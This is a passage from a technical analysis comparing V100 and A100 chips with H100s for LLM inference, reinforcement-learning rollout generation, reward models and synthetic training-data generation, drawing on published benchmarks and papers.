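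An exchange rate needs no such correction if both chips fall short of the speed their bandwidth allows by the same fraction. Chen's measurements allow a check. He timed three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on an A100, an H100 and two cheaper chips, generating one sequence at a time at four context lengths. In the twelve comparisons between the A100 and the H100, the A100 ran at 0.61 to 0.84 of the H100's speed. Bandwidth predicts 0.61, so the A100 never did worse than predicted. With Llama 3.1 8B, a step at 2,048 tokens of context took 19.3 milliseconds on the A100 and 16.1 on the H100, a ratio of 0.83. At 16,384 tokens the times were 41.5 and 26.1, a ratio of 0.63, which is very close to the prediction.

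The A100 does better than expected at short context because generating each token involves a fixed delay. The server's CPU has to start some 300 small programs on the AI chip, which takes about as long for a fast chip as for a slow one. When Chen replaced the separate starts with a single recorded sequence, the H100's time on one model fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, while the L4, a slow inference chip, sped up by only 3%. Good software would therefore restore some of the H100's lead, as would larger batches, which spread the delay over more tokens. For a well-run cluster, an exchange rate of 0.6 looks sound, but 0.8 is too generous.

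*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found a related effect in a more unusual test, with a 3-billion-weight model, 32 sequences and 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's L40S matched or beat an H100 with more than twice its bandwidth on four of the five kinds of matrix multiplication measured. The H100 was faster only on the largest, because the others were too small to occupy all of its processing units.

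Public evidence on the V100 is much thinner. Most of the recent tests come from companies that rent the chips out, and they don't include comparisons with H100s. E2E Networks' *NVIDIA a30 vs v100 for llM inference*, from an Indian cloud provider, tested four 32 GB V100s in 2026 and found they could run models of up to 32 billion weights. They produced 3.4 tokens per second per watt, compared with 4.1 for four A30s, a smaller chip of the A100's generation. Database Mart's *3×V100 vLLM Benchmark* reports serving models of up to 14 billion weights on three V100s, with 50 and 100 requests at a time. These tests show that V100s can run models with common inference software, but the estimate of the V100's rate relative to an H100's still depends on the calculation.

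### Fitting a large model

An 8-billion-weight model is tiny by current standards. Beam's weights take up 934 GiB at 16 bits, so they would need 30 V100s, even with no room for working memory. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB, and a "32 GB" V100 has 32 GiB.) Reflection's inference software leaves a tenth of each chip's memory free, so the weights alone need 33 V100s, which takes five eight-chip servers.

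Forty V100s would have about 220 GiB left for caches, roughly a fifth of what remains on eight of Nvidia's B300s. These are the Blackwell chips on which Reflection tested inference. Modern chips can also run short of memory for caches. When Reflection put the 16-bit model on four B300s, the caches had room for only 213,000 tokens, or about 21 rollouts of 10,000 tokens.

Beam's mixture-of-experts design makes the V100's slow arithmetic less of a handicap, because each token needs few of the weights but different sequences need different ones. A batch of a hundred sequences needs nearly all the weights at every step, according to a formula of Erdil's that treats the choice of experts as random. The chips then read about a trillion bytes to do 4.7 trillion FLOP. At under 5 FLOP per byte, memory bandwidth would limit the V100s, and their arithmetic on the weights would become the limit only at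 a batch of about 3,000 sequences.

Spreading a model over five servers means relying on the slow links that make V100s so unsuitable for the main run. Forty V100s together could read Beam's weights in 28 milliseconds, but if every layer were divided among all forty, the chips would have to exchange intermediate results several times per layer. Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer, and his estimates for H100 servers put the delay at about 20 microseconds per exchange across five servers. Over Beam's 52 layers, that adds about 4 milliseconds per token, plus the time to move the data, which grows with the batch.

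Giving each server a fifth of the layers would cut the traffic to a few transfers per token. But to keep all five servers busy, the operator would have to split the sequences into five smaller batches, so each server would process only a fifth as many sequences each time it read its weights. For a model like Beam, it is better to put different experts on different chips and send each token only to the chips it needs. Erdil finds that this takes far less communication than dividing every layer. The links still slow inference, but less than they slow training, because inference has no gradients to exchange.

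Erdil also compared the generations directly, using a fuller version of his model that includes these delays. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, he calculated the fastest speed at which each kind of chip could write one sequence:

| Chip | Fastest speed for one sequence (tokens/s) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 105 | 102 |
| A100 | 132 | 32 |
| H100 | 152 | 24 |

V100s can therefore get within about a third of the H100's speed on a single sequence, but only with more than four times as many chips. Erdil also concludes that each new generation produced tokens only about 25% faster for the same money. That figure depends on rental prices, which he put at $0.42 an hour for a V100 and $2.10 for an H100. For a state that already owns its chips, the number of chips needed matters more than this cost comparison.

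Another option is to keep most of the weights in the server's ordinary memory, but the chip's connection to that memory is slow. Nvidia lists the V100's standard link to the rest of the server at 32 GB per second, 28 times slower than the chip's own memory. Software can reduce the traffic by having the server's CPU do part of the arithmetic. *PDScope* (2026), which does this for mixture-of-experts models, kept its lead over rival programs in decode when it was moved to a V100. Prefill with one of the models, Qwen3, slowed markedly under all the programs, partly because of the slow link. This approach can run a large model on few chips, but not at high volume.

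### What compression recovers

Weight-only compression stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits, and the chip converts it back to 16 bits just before multiplying, so an older chip can use it without circuits for the smaller format. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B shrinks to about 4 GB, and the V100's ceiling for one sequence rises from 56 to about 220 tokens per second.

Using fewer bits per weight doesn't reduce the arithmetic, however, so arithmetic becomes the limit at a smaller batch size. On the V100, that batch size falls from 139 sequences to 69 with 8-bit weights and 35 with 4-bit weights. Large batches of short texts therefore gain little from the smaller weights.

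With long contexts, compression helps mainly by freeing memory. In the earlier example with sequences of 10,000 tokens, the V100 could hold 21 sequences instead of 12, and its output would rise from 340 to 600 tokens per second. With the same compression, an H100's output would rise from 2,040 to 2,430 tokens per second. The V100's exchange rate against the H100 would therefore improve from 0.17 to 0.25, close to the limit set by its bandwidth.

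Compressing a large model also reduces the number of chips that must work together. Reflection released Beam in two smaller versions. The chip counts below cover only the weights.

| Weights of Beam | Size (GiB) | 32 GB V100s | 80 GB A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 934 | 30 | 12 |
| 8-bit | 469 | 15 | 6 |
| Mostly 4-bit | about 274 | 9 | 4 |

With 8-bit weights, Beam would fit on a single server of eight A100s, with some memory left for caches. Two V100 servers could just hold the 8-bit weights, and with 4-bit weights they would have almost half their memory free. Neither kind of chip could run Reflection's released files, which also call for 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, but weights stored at those sizes for later conversion would take up about the same space.

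Compression reduces quality only slightly. In Reflection's tests, the 8-bit version kept 99.9% of the original's median benchmark score and the 4-bit version kept 99.0%. Weight-only compression should do no worse at the same number of bits, because it leaves the intermediate results at 16 bits.

The speed gain is less certain because it depends on how well the conversion software suits the chip. On an L4, Chen measured a 7-billion-weight model at 62.3 milliseconds per step with 16-bit weights. Three programs using roughly 4-bit weights reduced that to 59.4, 45.2 and 17.4 milliseconds. The fastest was written for the L4's generation. The 45.2-millisecond program relies on code tuned for the A100's generation, so A100 owners already have suitable code, but V100 owners might have to write their own.

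Modern chips also benefit from compression, often more than old ones, because they can do arithmetic in fewer bits. When Reflection required each user to receive 50 tokens per second, four B300s running the 4-bit version of Beam produced six times as much output per chip as eight B300s running the 16-bit version, while four running the 8-bit version produced 1.6 times as much. Comparing a compressed model on V100s with an uncompressed one on modern chips would therefore understate the modern chips' advantage.

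For long-context decode with a model that fits comfortably in memory, an 80 GB A100 is worth about 0.6 of an H100, and a 32 GB V100 is worth between 0.15 and 0.25. The V100 figure is less certain because nobody has published a direct comparison and it assumes software that uses the chip well.

### Ageing software

Nvidia has begun to withdraw that software support for the V100. Programmers write code for its chips with a set of tools called CUDA. Version 13 can no longer build programs for the V100, according to Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, but programs built with version 12.9 or earlier will continue to run. Nvidia will support the last driver for the chip, from the 580 series, until mid-2028.

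PyTorch, the most widely used framework for neural networks, removed the V100 from its CUDA 12.8 version because an Nvidia library it depends on had stopped supporting the chip, according to PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*. Its next release still offers a version for CUDA 12.6, which PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* calls the legacy build. Some more specialized programs don't support the V100 at all. *PDScope* had to leave a competing system, KTransformers, out of its V100 tests because KTransformers supports nothing older than the A100's generation.

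A V100 will keep working with old software tools, which its owner can use indefinitely. But new models often have new kinds of layers, and someone has to write fast V100 code for them. A large state program could assign engineers to this and spread the cost over thousands of chips. A small program would more likely run models that the old software already handles, or accept slower code. The A100 doesn't have this problem yet, because the CUDA 13 version of PyTorch still supports it.

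## Can older chips generate rollouts for reinforcement learning?

The exchange rates so far are for chips that only have to generate text. Rollouts must also reach the trainer while the model that generated them is still similar to the one being trained. Enough old chips can match the total output of a few new ones, but adding more old chips doesn't make any single rollout finish sooner.

### The asynchronous loop

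An asynchronous system generates rollouts and updates the weights at the same time, instead of waiting for each batch to finish. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RollArt*, describe one such system, which engineers at Alibaba helped to build. It repeats five steps:

1. The rollout chips generate attempts continuously, and each finished attempt goes to a program or model that scores it.
2. Scored rollouts collect in a buffer until there are enough for a batch.
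3. The rollout chips pause and load the newest weights.
4. They recompute the key-value caches of unfinished attempts, which came from the old weights, and carry on.
5. Meanwhile, the trainer computes gradients on the batch and produces the next version of the weights.

Gradients travel only between the trainer's chips. The rollout chips send back text and scores, and the largest transfer between the model and a test environment in the RollArt experiments was 2.7 megabytes. Chips that share one copy of the model still need fast links to each other, but the training and rollout chips can be in different buildings. Li and colleagues connected the two groups at 20 gigabits (2.5 GB) per second, less than a hundredth of a single V100's NVLink bandwidth. *AREAL-HEX* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 1.5 GB per second.

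### How much staleness can training absorb?

RollArt aborts any rollout that began more than a set number of model versions ago, by default one. Relaxing this limit shortened each training step by a factor of at most 1.22. With a limit of two, a 32-billion-parameter model improved faster at first but took longer to reach the target score. Li and colleagues' system, CadenceRL, instead limits the amount of work in progress. Allowing more work at once raised output up to a point and then lowered it, while individual rollouts kept getting slower.

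The usual training methods also correct for staleness. For each token, the trainer divides the probability that the current model would write it by the probability the older model gave it when generating it. If a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.23, the ratio is 1.15, and the trainer weights that token's contribution by 1.15. Once the ratio leaves a set range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, the method stops pushing the token's probability further in that direction. This works well when the two models differ only slightly, but when they differ a lot, many tokens fall outside the range and the work of generating them is partly wasted.

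Beam's developers set no hard limit on the age of the tokens used in training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, tokens were on average five model versions old when the trainer used them, but the probabilities that the old and current models gave them typically differed by less than 1%, and training stayed stable throughout. In the RollArt test, however, a limit of two versions slowed the model. The two results are compatible because how much a model changes at each update depends on the training settings, so no single number of versions marks the point at which slow chips become useless.

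If rollouts take twice as long and the trainer keeps its pace, twice as many must be in progress at any time, and the average token is up to twice as old when the trainer uses it. How much longer rollouts would take on a V100 depends on the time per decoding step. A chip that has filled its memory with weights and caches reads all of it at each step, so the time per step is roughly its memory capacity divided by its bandwidth, or 36 milliseconds for a 32 GB V100, 40 for an 80 GB A100 and 24 for an H100.

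For the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier calculation, a V100 can generate 12 sequences at once at up to 28 tokens per second each, and an H100 can generate 48 at up to 42 tokens per second each. Six V100s are needed to match the H100's total output, but each rollout takes only about one and a half times as long on a V100. When both chips are full, low total output is therefore a bigger handicap for the V100 than staleness. The V100 does much worse on the last few long rollouts of a batch, because its maximum speed for a single sequence is only about a quarter of the H100's.

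### Mixed clusters of Nvidia chips

Yan and colleagues compared three clusters that cost about the same to rent, at $163 to $171 an hour. One had 32 H800s, another had 88 H20s, and the third had 24 of each, using the H20s to generate rollouts and the H800s to train. With models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights, the mixed cluster ran 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as the other two. In the paper's main evaluation, it had 1.31 to 1.50 times the throughput of H800s alone.

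Another test in the paper comes closer to measuring how many modern chips such a split frees. A mixed cluster costing $86.64 an hour roughly matched the throughput of 24 H800s. At the paper's prices, that cluster must have contained 8 H800s and 24 H20s, so the H20s did the work of about 16 H800s.

The result does not transfer directly to V100s. The H20 belongs to the H100's generation, and Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market with much slower arithmetic but very fast memory. Gao and colleagues list it at 148 TFLOPS, close to the V100's 125, but it has three times the V100's memory (96 GB) and more than four times its bandwidth (4 TB/s). The experiment shows that a chip with slow arithmetic can still generate rollouts, but it doesn't test a chip whose memory is also small and slow.

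Even the H20 generated tokens more slowly than its bandwidth would predict. The costs per token that Yan and colleagues report imply that one H20 generated about 0.95 times as many tokens as one H800, although it has about 1.2 times the bandwidth. (This comparison uses the H800 bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s that both Gao and Li give. Yan and colleagues list 2 TB/s, which would make the shortfall larger.) A likely reason is that arithmetic starts to limit the H20 at a batch of only 37 sequences, compared with 139 for the V100. If a V100 does this work at 0.17 to 0.25 times the speed of an H100, replacing those 16 H800s would take about 65 to 95 V100s.

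How well a chip generates rollouts depends on the kind of task. Gao and colleagues' RollArt paper compared six H20s with two H800s, two sets that cost about the same. On mathematics problems with few turns and long chains of thought, the H20s took 49% to 79% of the H800s' time. On FrozenLake, a game that takes 20 to 100 turns, the H800s took 53% to 98% of the H20s' time. Per chip, the H20 was therefore 0.42 to 0.68 times as fast as the H800 on mathematics but only 0.18 to 0.33 times as fast on the game, where the model repeatedly has to read a growing history.

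In tests of RollArt, 64 H800s and 24 H20s, each given the tasks that suited it, completed training steps 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as 72 H800s generating all the rollouts. Alibaba has also used RollArt for a week-long run on more than 3,000 chips, training a mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of weights. Although five chips generated rollouts for every chip in the trainer, the trainer spent up to 62% of an iteration waiting. The run shows that rollout and training chips can work separately at scale, and that the supply of rollouts remains the bottleneck.

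In tests, HetRL, a system by He and colleagues, ran on a more varied collection of hardware: 24 A100s, 24 L40Ss and 16 L4s. The L40S has slightly less memory bandwidth than a V100, and the L4 has a third as much. Using all 64 chips gave 1.57 to 2.0 times the throughput of the 24 A100s alone. The extra chips added 52% to the cluster's nominal memory bandwidth and 143% to its nominal arithmetic speed, so the throughput gain of 57% to 100% fell between the two. (The paper's headline figure, 9.17 times, compares HetRL with other software on the same hardware.) Chips with slow memory can therefore contribute, though the models in these tests had at most 14 billion weights and generated at most 1,024 tokens per answer, which is very short for reasoning.

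### A chip much like the V100

CadenceRL, published in September 2026, offers the closest evidence on V100s. Li and colleagues generated rollouts on two Chinese chips, Iluvatar CoreX's BI-V150 and Huawei's A910X, and kept the trainer on H800s. The BI-V150 resembles a V100 with slightly slower arithmetic and memory, and the A910X resembles an A100.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Rental price per hour | Bandwidth per dollar-hour (TB/s) |
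|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI-V150 | 96 | 32 | 0.80 | $0.22 | 3.6 |
| V100 | 125 | 32 | 0.9 | – | – |
| A910X | 313 | 64 | 1.94 | $0.67 | 2.9 |
| A100 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | – | – |
| H800 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | $2.00 | 1.7 |

The match is imperfect because the BI-V150 supports BF16, which the V100's tensor cores do not, and the V100 has much faster links to neighboring chips. But if a chip with the BI-V150's memory can keep up with asynchronous training, the V100's memory should not prevent it from doing the same.

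CadenceRL slows the drop in output as short rollouts finish and long ones remain. When a chip is running out of memory, the system removes its longest rollout to make room for shorter ones, then resumes that rollout when a chip has enough space. When the staleness limit stops new rollouts from starting, the system gathers the remaining long ones on the H800s so that the slower chips can load the next version of the weights and start generating again. If a rollout moves to a different kind of chip, the system transfers only its tokens, and the new chip recomputes the cache.

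This scheduling raised output by up to 48% and cut the 95th-percentile completion time (the time within which 95% of rollouts finish) by up to 64%. Both figures compare CadenceRL with the best rival scheduler on the same pool of chips, so they don't measure how old chips compare with new ones. The differences between pools are more useful for comparing chips.

The pool of 32 A910Xs produced more tokens per second than the pool of 32 BI-V150s. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to memory. Both kinds of chip worked in pairs, and a pair of A910Xs has 128 GB, compared with 64 GB for a pair of BI-V150s. The memory shortage also made rollouts wait for room on a chip. The next table gives the share of its lifetime that a long rollout spent waiting.

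| Rollout chips | Median | 75th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 BI-V150s | 1.6% | 37% | 81% |
| 32 A910Xs | 0.9% | 5% | 40% |
| 16 BI-V150s and 8 H800s | 1.6% | 18% | 61% |
| 16 BI-V150s, 16 A910Xs and 8 H800s | 0.6% | 3% | 40% |

On BI-V150s alone, most long rollouts ran almost without interruption, but a quarter of them waited for more than a third of their lifetime. Replacing half of those chips with eight H800s halved that figure. The 95th-percentile completion time was about the same in every pool with H800s, because the H800s always ran the longest rollouts. A small number of modern chips can take over the work that older chips do worst, but those modern chips are then unavailable for other jobs.

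The pool generated the most tokens per dollar with 16 A910Xs, 16 BI-V150s and no H800s. Adding eight H800s increased output and shortened completion times, but it lowered tokens per dollar because the H800s added 61% to the pool's memory bandwidth and 112% to its rental cost. Rental prices matter less to a state that already owns its chips.

All the mixed-pool tests used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. Li and colleagues also tested models with 14 billion and 32 billion weights, but only on H800s. They gave the trainer spare capacity to make differences between schedulers visible, so the results don't show how many BI-V150s are needed to keep a busy trainer supplied. Training quality was the same under all the schedulers over 30 updates, but that is too short a run to expose problems that build slowly.

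### Long rollouts

Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour. In about a fifth of training steps, at least one rollout had run for more than six hours. Waiting for such a rollout would have left thousands of chips idle.

Reflection therefore let unfinished rollouts continue across weight updates, so a later model version might finish an attempt that an earlier one started. It recorded which version generated each token and discarded attempts that missed the deadline for their kind of task. RollArt instead starts more attempts than it needs and stops once enough have finished, which sped up rollouts by as much as 1.62 times in one test. Both methods have greater drawbacks on slow chips. Keeping the same deadlines means discarding more attempts, disproportionately the long ones at hard problems, while extending the deadlines in proportion to the slowdown increases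 staleness.

Some training methods, including Beam's, compare several attempts at the same task, so the trainer can't use a group of attempts until enough of them have finished. Differences in age within these groups were the largest source of staleness in Beam's run. A mixed pool would increase the staleness if it sent some attempts at a task to H100s and the rest to V100s. Assigning each group to a single kind of chip should avoid most of the problem.

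Before the main campaign, Reflection found that running more rollouts at once than its older inference chips could handle slowed each rollout without producing more tokens in total.

Slow chips lengthen only some parts of a rollout. When Gao and colleagues timed a software-engineering task on H800s, generation took 54% of each training step, starting the test environments took 15%, and the trainer took 23%. If only generation took twice as long and nothing overlapped, the whole step would take about one and a half times as long. A slow AI chip therefore delays tasks less when they spend much of their time compiling code or waiting for a website, although each waiting rollout either occupies scarce memory or loses its cache.

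### Sending new weights to many machines

Old chips make weight transfer harder because it takes more of them, and so more copies of the model, to produce the same output. Yan and colleagues found that updating a 14-billion-weight model over their 1.5 GB/s link took 113 seconds, compared with 26 seconds on H800s alone. Updates took up an average of 13.5% of the mixed cluster's running time, compared with 1.9% for H800s alone.

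Much of this delay can overlap with other work. In RollArt, the trainer sends the weights once to a store in the rollout cluster's ordinary memory, and the rollout chips fetch them over faster local links. For a 32-billion-weight model, doing these transfers one after the other would have stopped generation for 157 seconds. Overlapping them with generation reduced the pause to under 10 seconds. The weights still take just as long to arrive, so the chips spend less time idle but generate some rollouts with older weights.

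The other remedy is to send less data. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that borrows idle chips from clusters that serve customers, which may be in another data center. The paper reports that more than 95% of a model's stored weights stay exactly the same from one reinforcement-learning update to the next, probably because most changes are too small to alter a 16-bit number. Sending only the changed weights cut transfer times to 20 seconds or less over a 20-gigabit link, in tests with models of up to 32 billion weights.

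A full 16-bit copy of a model the size of Beam is about a terabyte and would take nearly seven minutes to send at 20 gigabits per second. If only 5% of the weights changed, the new values would total 50 GB and take 20 seconds, plus the time to send their positions. A thousand copies of Beam would need 40,000 V100s, and sending the weights to each copy separately would overwhelm any trainer. Reflection's machines instead passed the weights to one another, and each group checked its copy before using it. With such a relay, the trainer's outgoing traffic hardly depends on the number of rollout machines.

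Weight transfer is therefore an engineering problem rather than a fundamental obstacle, but it requires a connection that can carry tens of gigabytes every few minutes.

### Disagreements between chips

The trainer and the rollout chips can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with the same weights, because they add numbers in different orders, run different software and may use different number formats. The correction for staleness assumes the recorded probabilities are accurate, so these differences distort what the model learns.

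Beam's developers could separate this effect from staleness. Their standard measure of disagreement was 0.000087 just after a restart, when both sides had identical weights, compared with a median of 0.00022 during normal running. So about 40% of the usual disagreement remained without staleness, even on modern chips of a single type.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to small numerical differences, because a tiny one can send a token to another expert and change everything calculated after that. Reflection recorded which experts processed each token during rollouts and had the trainer use the same ones. If a model with Beam's 52 layers used eight experts per token in each layer, the record would take about 400 bytes per token, or 4 megabytes for a rollout of 10,000 tokens. That is far larger than the text but small compared with the weights. Reflection also ran the most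 sensitive parts of the model in 32-bit arithmetic during both rollouts and training, which would slow an old chip somewhat.

He and colleagues found that mixing kinds of chip had a negligible effect on training quality. But their model had only 1.7 billion weights and was not a mixture-of-experts model, and all of their chips supported BF16. The V100 would have to use the older FP16 format. FP16 can store most BF16 weights exactly, since it keeps more significant digits, but it cannot hold any number above 65,504. A model trained in BF16 may produce intermediate results above that limit, which someone would have to find and rescale. This problem hardly affects A100s, because they support BF16. Nobody has published a test of V100 rollouts with a modern BF16 trainer, so this is the least certain part of the case for V100s.

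### Tasks with a lot of reading

In the ROSE experiments, input made up 77% of all tokens in one game-like task with many turns and 86% in another. Caching made rollouts up to 3.4 times as fast when chips were scarce.

Even with caching, the model still has to process a lot of input. Beam's uncached input exceeded its output despite a cache-hit rate above 94%, so the model must have received more than 16 tokens of input for each token it generated. Some of the processing was a side effect of asynchronous training, because after each weight update the system recomputed a rollout's whole history at the next turn. A slower rollout spans more updates and so needs more recomputation.

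To see how this affects the exchange rate, suppose the 8-billion-weight model takes 20 turns to complete a task. Each turn it reads 750 new tokens and writes 250, so its context grows to 20,000 tokens and averages about 10,000. The table gives the minimum chip time per rollout both when the chip keeps its cache and when it has to recompute the whole history every turn.

| Chip | Cache kept (seconds) | History recomputed (seconds) | Exchange rate, cache kept | Exchange rate, history recomputed |
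|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16.6 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| A100 | 4.8 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| H100 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 1 | 1 |

Losing the cache more than doubles the work on every chip, but it lowers the A100's performance relative to the H100 more than it lowers the V100's, because the A100's advantage is in memory bandwidth, which reading barely uses. The V100 has so little memory that it does almost as badly at writing as at reading. In practice, the V100 would also lose its caches more often, because it has less room to keep them while a rollout waits for a tool.

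Engineers can send tasks with many turns to modern chips and single-turn tasks to old ones, as RollArt does with its two chip types. They can also split each rollout, with fast chips reading the input and slower ones writing the output. When Gao and colleagues split rollouts between H800s and H20s, the rollouts sped up by only 3% to 5% for an ordinary 32-billion-weight model and by 11% to 21% for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. Splitting rollouts this way also requires old chips to sit near the modern ones and have good links to them, because the reading chip has to pass on its cache, which is 1.3 GB at 10,000 tokens for the model in the example.

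### Reward and judge models

When a simple program can't score a rollout, a model has to do it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, involves four models, as He and colleagues explain. The *actor* is the model being trained. A *reward model* scores its answers, and a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the original actor, helps keep the actor from changing too much. The *critic* estimates how well an attempt is likely to turn out. GRPO, a newer method, compares several attempts at the same task instead of using a critic.

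The critic learns during training, so it belongs with the trainer. The reward and reference models do not change, so the machines that run them never need new weights, and they are the easiest part of the loop to move to older chips. However, these models mostly process finished text, the work on which older chips compare worst with newer ones. A judge model that generates its reasoning before giving a verdict spends more of its time on decode, so it suits an A100 better.

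Needing several older chips to replace one newer chip matters less when the job is small. Gao and colleagues reserved four H800s for a 7-billion-weight reward model and found them only 7.4% busy on average, because finished rollouts arrive in bursts. In another test, they moved the reward model to a shared service and used its four H800s to generate rollouts instead. This doubled the number of chips generating rollouts, and the time per step fell from 158 to 77 seconds. The service may not have used older chips, but a model of this size fits on one 32 GB V100, so a modest number of V100s could probably have freed the same four H800s.

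For software tasks, Beam's judge read only the final code changes, a small amount of text per rollout. A judge may still need to be large to recognize subtle cheating, and it would then have the same memory problems as the model it judges. It also has to answer reliably, because under one setting Beam's system counted a rollout as failed if the judge did not respond after several tries. An overloaded judge would therefore cause good rollouts to be counted as failures.

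### Which models and tasks suit which chip?

The sorting below rests on calculations and on tests with similar chips, since none of these experiments used V100s.

| Work | V100 (32 GB) | A100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Models up to about 8 billion weights, few turns | Suitable, preferably in pairs | Well suited |
| Models of 14 to 32 billion weights, few turns | Possible on two to four chips | Well suited on one or two chips |
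| Very long rollouts | Poor, better left to faster chips | Usable, with some delay |
| Many turns with tools | Poor | Usable if caches survive |
| Models the size of Beam | Five servers per copy, probably not worthwhile | One server per copy at 8 bits, plausible |
| Small, fixed reward models | Suitable | Suitable |

Splitting a model across two V100s makes sense even when it fits on one, because it leaves room for more caches. A 64,000-token rollout of the 8-billion-weight model has a cache of more than 8 GB. One V100 can hold the weights and one such cache, while two V100s sharing a copy of the weights can hold five. A 32-billion-weight model needs four V100s, which leaves half of their memory for caches.

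Beam is a borderline case for generating rollouts on older chips. On V100s, the slow links between servers and the switch to FP16 are both drawbacks. Running a compressed copy on a single server of A100s avoids these problems, but compression would increase the mismatch with the trainer, and the weights would have to be compressed again after every update.

Neither chip suits the largest models. A model with ten trillion weights, the size Nvidia uses to advertise Rubin, takes up 5 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight. The weights alone would fill 157 V100s or 63 A100s, caches would need more memory, and the computation for each token would have to cross many servers. The model's developer could still use old chips to run small reward models, but would have to generate the rollouts on modern hardware.

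## Can older chips write and filter training data, and run evaluations?

A chip that generates rollouts has to run the model being trained, whatever its size, and keep receiving its new weights. Writing and filtering training data avoids both requirements, because the developer can pick a smaller model, load it once and leave it running for weeks. Evaluation also requires the model being trained, but the model seldom has to run quickly.

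### Work with no trainer waiting

Each document is a separate job. *PTP* (2026), which describes a method in which one model writes short texts to train another, calls this kind of generation "trivially parallelizable". The text also doesn't become outdated while a slower chip finishes it, so a document that takes a V100 ten minutes is as useful as the same document from an H100 in five.

Small numerical differences between chips distort reinforcement learning, but they matter little here because the new model learns only from the finished text. Engineers still have to compress the chosen model's weights and make sure it works in the V100's FP16 format, but they only have to do each once.

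Older chips could keep writing training data after modern chips have started the main run. Reflection put all of Beam's pretraining text into its exact order before training on it, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes a way to add valuable data that arrives later, by leaving the part already used unchanged and rebuilding only the rest. A trillion tokens of English is only four or five terabytes of text, which fits on one large hard drive.

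### What models write

The most common kind of synthetic data is rephrased web text. A program gives a model a web page and asks it to rewrite the content in another form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. *BeyondWeb* (2025) finds that rephrasing gives broader coverage with less computing than having a large model write new text from its own knowledge. The model needs to know much less because the facts come from the page.

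Writing solved problems demands more of the model. The main stage of Beam's mid-training used 850 billion tokens, 90% of them new data rather than pretraining text. Much of the new data was worked problems in science and programming. Reflection's pipeline turned derivations from research papers into self-contained tasks that withheld the result. Models then wrote solutions, which the pipeline checked against the paper's answer or by running code. It sent failed solutions back for a limited number of retries and discarded those that were still wrong, so the chips generate more text than the developer keeps.

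To record an agent session, a developer has a model work through a task with tools, such as a command line, and keeps the log of a successful attempt for another model to imitate. These sessions strain a chip in much the same way as rollouts with many turns, so V100s handle them poorly. They are somewhat easier than rollouts because the model's weights stay fixed, so the chip never has to recompute a session's history after an update.

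### What the published pipelines cost

The best-documented recent pipeline comes from the AI company Hugging Face. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, describe FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text. The generator (the model that does the writing) was SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion weights. On 100 H100s it wrote about 9,200 tokens per second per chip, so the whole job took about six days. The paper compares the cost with those of earlier datasets:

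| Dataset | Generator | Tokens (billions) | H100-hours | H100-hours per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion weights | 486 | about 14,700 | 30 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 | over 10,000 | over 400 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 400 | about 352,000 | 880 |

The choice of generator therefore changes the cost per token by a factor of about 29. Finding a good recipe adds to the cost. Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens in their experiments, and a single test configuration took from 8 chip-days to more than 15 chip-months.

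The company DatologyAI generated 8 trillion tokens of training data for Trinity Large, a model from the American developer Arcee, in one of the largest publicly documented efforts of this kind. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), 6.5 trillion of these tokens were rephrased web text, and most of the rest were multilingual text and code. DatologyAI's software can spread the work over clusters that mix several types of chip, which an owner of old hardware would need it to do.

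### A trillion tokens on 10,000 old chips

Suppose 10,000 chips have to write a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 8B, the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier calculations. The estimate below assumes 16-bit weights and one copy of the model per chip. The V100s have 32 GB of memory, and the A100s and H100s have 80 GB. Each chip writes as many texts at once as its memory can hold and reaches half the speed that its bandwidth and arithmetic allow, roughly what the measured A100 achieved.

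The time depends on the length of the texts. In the rephrasing job, the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 1,000. In the long-solution job, it reads a short question and writes 20,000 tokens.

| Chip | Rephrasing (tokens/s per chip) | Time for 10,000 chips | Long solutions (tokens/s per chip) | Time for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 880 | 1.3 days | 170 | 6.8 days |
| A100 | 2,900 | 10 hours | 620 | 1.9 days |
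| H100 | 5,600 | 5 hours | 1,020 | 1.1 days |

In the V100 row for rephrasing, the memory left after loading the weights holds the caches of 81 texts at their average length of 1,500 tokens. Reading the full 32 GB takes 36 milliseconds and yields one token per text, or about 2,280 tokens per second. Time spent reading the source documents lowers that to 1,760, and halving it for real-world losses gives 880.

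Several measurements bear on these assumptions. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) includes tests of an A100 running a 3-billion-weight Llama model that read 4,096 tokens and wrote 1,024. The best result was 1,222 tokens per second with one popular inference program and 1,762 with another. The method used here gives a limit of about 2,750 for that job, so the programs reached 44% and 64% of it. Not all software gets this close to the limit. In the *PTP* experiments, an A100 took about an hour to write 38 million tokens with a model of only 0.6 billion weights, or about 10,600 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic speed would allow more than 200,000.

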